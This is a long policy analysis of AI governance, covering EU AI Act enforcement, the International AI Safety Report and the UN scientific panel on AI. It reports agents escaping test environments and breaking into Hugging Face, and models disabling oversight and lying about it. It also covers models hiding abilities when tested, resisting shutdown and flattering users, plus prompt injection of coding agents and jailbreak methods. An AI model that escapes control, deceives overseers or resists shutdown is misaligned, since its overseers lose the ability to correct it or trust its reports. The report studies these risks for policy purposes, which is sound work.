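An alert needs the votes of a majority of members, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for changes. The Office can ask for more details before the two weeks begin, and it can close the alert without acting.

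The panel may struggle to issue an alert quickly, because it needs evidence to persuade 31 people but can't demand that evidence from a company. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Office to have the Commission request information, but the Office may refuse. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide pay only for tasks that the Office has requested. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alerts, but it records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

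### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- **Safety and security:** The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.
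- **Training data and copyright:** It asked more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, and had not joined the informal dialogues, to do so and to explain how they comply with copyright law.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Leading Chinese developers have stayed out of the EU code, and an EU request is one of the few ways a foreign authority can get binding answers from them.

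The Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the Office sent them on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* instead dates requests about the incidents to October.

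On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By early December 2026 the Commission had therefore announced no formal case or fine under these powers. The investigation it began in January 2026 into the social network X over the chatbot Grok is under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

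The AI Office's four months without a formal case do not suggest unusual caution, since the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act in a similar way. That law's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the cases still changed how platforms treated the law.

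The first AI case could be harder to win because some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. If the Court of Justice rejected the official's view, the Commission would need to show a different breach.

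### What the AI Omnibus changed

Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to simplify the Act, and it reduced the paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) give the new dates:

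| Subject | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force from 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on sale |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Unchanged |
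| The Commission's powers over those providers | Unchanged, from 2 August 2026 |
| AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The delays therefore did not weaken the rules on systemic risk. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and to systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the Office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. If a Spanish start-up builds its own app on an OpenAI model, the Spanish authorities normally supervise the app while the Office supervises the model.

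This arrangement makes sense for safety, because an agent's dangerous behaviour may come partly from the model and partly from the tools around it. But the Office must also help national authorities enforce the new ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials who investigate systems that produce these images have less time to work on the risks of loss of control or biological weapons.

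### Too few staff?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team 34. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. If everyone in the safety and compliance teams did this work, the Office would have 72 people on it, or 110 with all 38 new posts, which is 50 short of the target. The gap is probably larger, since some of these people work on other parts of the Act.

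Pour Demain's figure is one group's estimate, and a small team can still do a lot if it chooses its cases well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and argues that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office's first requests went to a much wider group, but asking 30 companies for missing summaries takes little expertise, while evaluating one frontier model could occupy much of the safety team for weeks.

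The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it can hire people to run them, the Commission would depend less on companies' test results.

### Working with other governments

The EU could share some of this work through the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members also include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that the members are developing common approaches to evaluating models and documenting the results, so that a test in one country is useful in another.

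The EU can compel companies to provide access to their models, and any testing methods it develops with full access to a model's weights could also help the other members. The test results will be harder to share, because the Commission's procedural rules restrict the disclosure of business secrets it obtains for formal proceedings.

### Does enforcement in Europe make AI safer elsewhere?

Supporters of the AI Act hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because it is simpler than running two versions of a product. This is plausible for general-purpose AI. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office, the results also apply to the same model sold in Brazil, and better protection of the model's weights benefits people outside the EU too.

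There is some evidence that EU rules have effects outside the EU, such as the influence of EU law that Hersey noticed in companies' Hiroshima reports. But the leading signatories of the EU code already had safety policies, and signing it does not show that they made any model safer. Some benefits may also be limited to the EU, since a provider can comply with an order to restrict a model there while selling it unchanged elsewhere.

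Critics worry that companies will launch their models late in Europe or not at all. The Act lets them exclude the EU from a model's distribution. Uncertainty may be a stronger reason for delay than the fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single penalty.

The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission had no power to compel access at the time, so AI Act enforcement can't have caused the delay. Critics can still point out that Europe had to wait for a leading model, but the episode is better evidence that voluntary requests are slow.

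The large American developers have stayed in the EU market since August. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the first information requests, and Google told The Next Web that it would meet all applicable rules. Virkkunen told dpa that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough. The Act is meant to allow time for proper testing, even if that delays a launch, but a delay caused only by paperwork would make European users wait without making them safer.

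American pressure may threaten the Act's influence more than companies leaving would. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke the same response. If the Commission avoided penalising American companies because of such threats, developers in other countries would have less reason to take its rules seriously.

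## The International AI Safety Report and its use by the three bodies

Governments that want to regulate general-purpose AI get much of their information about it from the companies that build it. The Safety Report gives them another source, in which independent experts review the published research. The EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser to the report, and several of its contributors also work on the EU's rules or for the UN Panel.

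### From Bletchley to the second edition

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including those of the United States and China, declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They also wanted a shared scientific account of those risks. The UK government, which hosted the summit, commissioned this account, the International AI Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition.

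| Edition | Date | Subject | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | The same, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk | Over 30 countries and organisations |
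| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management | Over 30 countries and organisations |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Risks at the frontier of AI | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

The Key Updates are short reports on recent developments. Bengio's team introduced them because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

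The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. Its refusal is consistent with the position it took later that month in New Delhi, where it rejected global governance of AI altogether. China, India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia continued to back the report. American scientists still helped write the 2026 edition, including researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

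Each government that backs the report nominates one person to its Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback but does not endorse any policy. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Only two ministers, from the UK and India, wrote forewords to the 2026 edition.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names 33 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of each part. The writers then combine the parts into a single draft and send it to the Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind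 and Meta, but not the leading Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The writers must consider all this feedback, but they have full discretion over the content, so governments can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports line by line. That process is slower than the Safety Report's, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown or ignore afterwards.

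The UK has a larger role in the report than any other government. Its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright. This doesn't give the UK control over the findings, but the series would need another host if a future British government withdrew its support.

The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Even its chapter on managing risk only describes what companies and governments do and how well it seems to work. Bengio was less reserved in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, where he argued that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He also thought it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement.

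The rule makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, although it did not keep the United States among the supporters. It also lets each government draw its own message from the text. In their forewords to the 2026 edition, the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity, while his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for fair access to computing power and data.

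### The evidence dilemma

The best AI systems improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Evidence of harm also arrives slowly, because researchers have to wait until people use a system and then work out what it caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. If a government acts early, it may adopt a useless or harmful rule that is hard to repeal. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

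Research on biological weapons shows how this happens. In "uplift" studies, researchers compare people who can use an AI system with people who have only the internet, to see whether AI helps them with tasks similar to those needed to make a weapon. The first studies found little or no effect, but they were small and went out of date as models improved. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. A government that relied on the early results would have been falsely reassured, but waiting for a definitive study might take a long time because laws and treaties restrict such experiments and researchers often have to test harmless substitutes.

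AI companies faced the same dilemma in 2025. Several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards, without requiring proof of danger.

Developers' secrecy makes the dilemma worse. Some models also make it worse because they can recognise a test and behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety.

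The UN Panel has adopted the idea, but with a different emphasis. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. This warning leaves out the danger of acting too soon. The Safety Report's version is more useful to a minister because it doesn't imply that every early rule is a good one.

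One way to reduce the problem is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger action. Companies do this when they make "if-then commitments", which tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds in their safety policies. Governments can also require companies to produce evidence before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, as the EU does for the most capable models. Both approaches still depend on tests that can detect the danger.

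### What the 2026 edition found

The main finding on capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that they improved quickly but unevenly. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one study, however, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster.

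The half-hour figure is for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. At a 50% success rate, it rises to just over two hours. The launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), referred to tasks of "multiple hours", which reflects the 50% success rate.

The findings on misuse are more worrying. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers judged that 23% of the best specialised AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another group found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. In cybersecurity, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether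 AI has increased the overall number or severity of cyberattacks, since better detection might explain part of the rise.

The International AI Safety Report set out three conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need the ability to escape human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory experiments had produced early signs of the first two. Some models, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, with some considering human extinction plausible and others dismissing it.

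Safeguards had improved, but none was reliable by itself. Attackers could still get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The International AI Safety Report describes "defence in depth", in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may work when another fails. This is harder for open-weight models, and the best of these were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous capability in a closed model could therefore soon appear in an open-weight model without dependable safeguards.

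### Where events have overtaken it

Parts of the 2026 edition aged within months. The United Nations report of July 2026 has newer figures for several of the same measures:

| Measure | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | Leading models above 80% | Best models around 95% |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Experts gave even odds of 75% by 2030 on its undergraduate-level problems | 88% in 2026 |
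| Time for the length of software tasks to double | About seven months | Four to seven months |
| People using AI every week | At least 700 million | Over a billion |

The most striking result is on FrontierMath, where models passed the level that experts had forecast for 2030 about four years early. The UN figure also covers harder problems than the forecast did. The same edition listed mathematics that requires new insight among the things AI could not do. AI has since settled research problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

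The change in doubling time has a large effect within a year. If the length of tasks an agent can handle doubled every seven months, an agent that starts with half-hour tasks would handle tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes after one year. If it doubled every four months, the agent would handle four-hour tasks.

The section on cyberattacks is also out of date. The report identified no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The finding on loss of control has held up better, partly because the report uses the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An agent that escapes from a test and is then stopped does not qualify. A policymaker who read only that finding could still underestimate how often agents now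 break the limits developers set.

The International AI Safety Report had other weaknesses from the start. One chapter states that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would multiply it by roughly 3,000 in five years. The report's summary of that chapter gives a 125-fold increase by 2030, equal to only three years of such growth.

### The OECD's scenarios

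The OECD developed four scenarios for AI in 2030 and worked with Bengio's team to include them in the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which refers readers to an OECD paper for the full analysis.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
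| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work with a computer and remember relevant facts | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks | The growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and sets its own plans towards broad goals | The falling cost and rising speed of DNA sequencing |

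The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and did not say which was most likely. This is reasonable given how much experts disagree, but it makes the scenarios hard to use. A government that prepared equally for all four would spend much of its effort on scenarios that never happen. Progress in 2026 makes an early stall less likely, though AI could still plateau before 2030.

The 2026 edition also describes the reports that companies submit to the OECD under the Hiroshima code of conduct. It cites them as an example of growing transparency and notes that practices vary widely between companies. In both cases, the Safety Report used information from the OECD.

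The Safety Report's influence on the OECD is harder to show. The OECD added an override clause to its AI Principles in 2024, but the clause grew out of the Bletchley summit. The revised Principles came out in the same month as the interim report, too early for the report to have caused the change.

### The EU code and its drafters

The Safety Report and the EU code of practice focus on very similar risks. The report's 2026 edition has a section on each of the code's four compulsory risks, although its section on weapons of mass destruction covers only biological and chemical weapons. The code's drafters could have drawn on the January 2025 edition, which covered similar risks and appeared while they were still working. They could not have drawn on the 2026 edition, which appeared seven months after the code.

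However, the drafters could have found most of the list elsewhere. The AI Act's preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control. The European Parliament approved that text in March 2024, two months before the interim report. Several companies' safety policies already covered these subjects.

The overlap of people is clearer. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code while he was also chairing the Safety Report. At least three of the eight people who wrote the code's safety and security chapter with him are credited in the 2026 edition of the report. Daniel Privitera advised Bengio on planning it, Marietje Schaake was a senior adviser, and Markus Anderljung was an informal reviewer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the EU's scientific panel chose as its chair, also reviewed it informally. Ideas could have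 passed through these people in either direction between the Safety Report and the EU's work, without any citation.

The 2026 edition cites the code several times, including as an example of how companies can divide responsibility for risk, but doesn't claim that the code works. It says it is too early to judge in detail how the new legal requirements in the EU, South Korea and California will affect companies' practices or actual risks.

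### The UN Panel's debt to the Safety Report

The UN Panel's preliminary report lists the First Key Update among its references. It describes general-purpose AI in almost the same words as the Safety Report and gives the evidence dilemma a central place. Both reports discuss concerns about models that recognise tests. Together, these points are good evidence that the Panel used the earlier work, though both groups also read the same research.

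Bengio is one of the Panel's two co-chairs, and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Because of this overlap, the two reports are not fully independent opinions when they agree about a danger. However, the overlap involves only three of the Panel's 40 members, and the Panel's report represents a broad consensus of all 40.

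The overlap has advantages, because few people understand both frontier AI and international negotiations. The UN Panel also had less than five months between its members' appointment and its first report, so starting from work that one of its co-chairs had already led probably saved time. The Panel nevertheless presents itself as something new. Its report describes existing expert assessments, without naming any, as valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity. The criticism about continuity does not fit the International AI Safety Report well, since that series had already produced five publications in under two years.

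### Did the Safety Report change any decisions?

A citation of the Safety Report suggests that the citing body knew of it, but showing influence requires evidence that a government or organisation would have decided differently without the report. It would be strong evidence if the European Commission lowered its compute threshold and gave a finding from the report as its reason. A draft that changed after its drafters read the report would also help.

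The links with the EU, the OECD and the UN do not meet this standard. Officials nominated advisers, experts moved between projects, and the UN Panel used one of the updates, but none of these links shows that a decision changed because of the Safety Report.

National governments have also helped to spread the report's findings. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published both updates on an official website, as *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). Each page names Liming Zhu, Australia's representative on the advisory panel, and four Australian organisations that contributed. Publishing the updates there makes Australian officials more likely to read them, but it doesn't show what the officials did afterwards.

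The summits provide little better evidence of the report's influence. Bengio's team released the 2026 edition shortly before the summit in New Delhi to inform the discussions there. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that such events help countries to coordinate informally. Informal coordination leaves few records, so his claim would be hard to test. The Safety Report may also have influenced the Global Dialogue in Geneva indirectly, through the UN Panel's report, which informed the Dialogue according to Tanner and colleagues. That influence would be very difficult to separate from the Panel's own.

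The best-documented change was to the Safety Report itself, and the UN clearly influenced it. After the UN created its Panel, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly so that the Safety Report and the Panel's report would complement each other.

The Safety Report may have had some effect despite this thin record. It makes no recommendations for governments to adopt, so its influence would mostly be on which risks officials worry about and which words they use. The spread of the term "evidence dilemma" to the UN is a small example. The number of countries on the advisory panel is not a measure of the report's influence.

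### Criticisms and replies

Critics can fairly object that the Safety Report draws on a narrow pool of experts. Of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition, only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an employer based outside Europe and North America. The advisory panel is much more diverse, with nominees from countries such as Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile, and the senior advisers include two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the advisers only comment on the text, and the writers choose which comments to accept.

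Most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking countries, so a wider group of writers would not solve the whole problem, but it might notice more of what that research leaves out. The Safety Report acknowledges that risks may differ between regions and that researchers know too little about Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Critics also commonly object to the report's emphasis on extreme risks, and narrowing the scope in 2026 strengthened their objection. Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a biased algorithm may wonder why a report on AI safety has a section on loss of control but none on discrimination. The writers reply that a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, because the evidence dilemma is worst there. They also leave other subjects to the UN Panel. This division of labour is sensible, provided that policymakers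 read both reports.

The choice of contributors also answers part of the complaint. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" and for doubting predictions of catastrophe. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report, and Kapoor was a writer. The report describes disagreements about extreme risks without settling them, and it also covers fraud, sexual deepfakes, employment and emotional dependence on chatbots. A more convincing criticism is that the 2026 edition has no separate section on the concentration of power, even though Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to create monopolies, or politicians to strengthen their hold on power.

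The report's hardest problem to fix is that its evidence goes out of date. The First Key Update described AI as "advancing far too fast" for one annual report to keep up. Shorter updates help, but careful review takes time, and each round of comments delays publication. The 2026 edition appeared about two months after its cut-off for evidence, which is quick for a 220-page document with over 100 contributors. Its descriptions of how AI is developed and why tests can mislead remain useful, but its statements about what AI cannot do need checking against newer evidence before anyone bases a rule on them.

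## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN Panel covers some of the same topics as the Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. The Panel has a different status because the General Assembly created it, appointed its 40 members and hears from its co-chairs up to twice a year.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington, the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international debate and concluded that the debate needed a common factual basis. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Member states accepted both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact but left the details to later negotiations.

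Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration and more say over who joined it. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies and from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for mandates on AI.

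According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators used that revision to limit the text to civilian AI, bar UN employees from membership and require disclosure of conflicts of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that each working group publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. But the final text requires only one report a year and lets the Panel decide whether to publish more.

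The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution, although it did at the same meeting for a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States objected six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members.

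### Forty members and a contested vote

Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 of them to the Assembly.

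Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, including two Americans and two Chinese, serving three-year terms that end in February 2029. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, so the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

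The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not regulate or stifle a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "non-transparent" way.

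Most of this criticism concerns powers the Panel does not have. It cannot regulate anything, and China and Russia together hold three of its 40 seats. The complaint about transparency is fairer. The UN has published its selection criteria and named the agencies that reviewed the applications, but its account does not explain how 2,600 applicants were narrowed to 40.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote on him separately.

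### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel to produce one summary report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and to present it at the Global Dialogue. The Panel may also produce thematic briefs. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so the resolution gives it no laboratory and no right to demand data from companies. Unlike the EU's AI Office, which can order a developer to hand over test results, the Panel has to wait for someone to publish them.

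The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which the Panel words as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under this rule, the Panel can find that developers largely design their own safety tests, but it should not tell governments to require outside testing.

In practice the Panel has not kept strictly to the rule against prescribing policy. Its preliminary report calls a move from policing content to regulating the design of persuasive systems the "most urgent governance shift required", and says legal incentives for safer systems are necessary. It also describes a UN platform for talks with AI developers as a promising option, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, treats the fund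 as the Panel's own proposal and points out that a country can build data centres and still depend on NVIDIA's chips and American cloud services. If readers mistake "may help" for a proposal, the rule protects the Panel from political argument less than intended.

### What the military exclusion removes

Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel therefore left out lethal autonomous weapons and every other military use of AI.

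The exclusion also applies to part of a civilian safety question. The Panel considers the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern" the military domain, but it still covers terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. If a model could help both an extremist group and an army laboratory make a pathogen more dangerous, the Panel could assess the risk from the group but not from the laboratory, even though the model, the biology and most of the evidence would be the same.

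The Panel did not say which cyberattacks count as military. It discusses threats to critical infrastructure at length, and both armed forces and criminals attack power grids. Under a strict reading of the resolution, it would have to ignore armed forces, which are among the most capable attackers.

Excluding military AI from the Panel's remit was probably necessary for consensus, since few governments want a UN body to examine their weapons programmes. The EU AI Act has a similar exclusion. But the same companies supply civilian and military customers, so a ministry that relied only on the Panel would have incomplete information about what those companies' models can do.

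### The preliminary report

The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It called the report preliminary because it had so little time. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

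The report has seven domains, and the range is much wider than the Safety Report's:

| Domain | One of its findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Frontier capabilities have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Turkish students did 48% better in maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, but underperformed in a later test |
| The economy | Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten or more |
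| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

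**Safety testing.** The United Nations report gives several reasons why a reassuring test result can be misleading. The answers may have been in the model's training data, so that it scores well on the test but badly on similar questions. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish between very capable models. A model that recognises a test, a problem the Safety Report also raises, could hide a dangerous ability, either because a person told it to or without being told to.

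The Panel discusses three responses. Testers can give models tasks to carry out in changing environments, which are harder to cheat on than a quiz but cost more to build. They can also look inside the model, for example by training a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether it is being honest, but outside evaluators of closed models seldom have the access this requires. Finally, developers and regulators can track what a system does after release, although there is no common standard for doing this without invading users' privacy.

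**Deception and control.** The Panel found that current oversight does not reliably catch a model that pretends to share its developer's goals or pursues hidden ones. It also says that adding a human reviewer, a popular remedy, does not automatically improve the result, whether the review happens at the end of a process or at every step. The Panel would rather involve people where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or requires ethical judgement. It adds that nobody has yet defined "human oversight" in measurable terms, such as how quickly an operator must be able to intervene or which actions must be reversible.

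Some of these findings rest on old sources. The Panel cites a 2024 survey for its statement that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, and its governance chapter cites a 2015 theoretical paper for the lack of reliable methods of control. Both predate the agents of 2026. The conclusions are probably still right, and the Panel found better evidence within weeks, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief used that incident to show that the conditions for loss of control had arisen outside a laboratory.

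The Panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because a model may be harmless by itself but dangerous when it has access to a bank account. Testing one agent at a time can miss what happens when several agents work together.

The Panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics and technical standards. It found them fragmented and concentrated at the level of individual companies. Some have no way to measure their effects, and others track only inputs. The Panel warns that governance could become "symbolic" as a result. The OECD's count of national AI policies has the same weakness, because it covers how many policies exist and not what they achieve. The Panel does not list its 40-plus types, and sorting them differently would give a different total, so the count is less useful than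 the Panel's findings about the instruments.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it, though he approves of a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. He has a point about the wording. In one place the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which omits the role of the companies that trained them. This omission matters because a court or regulator has to know which company made which choice.

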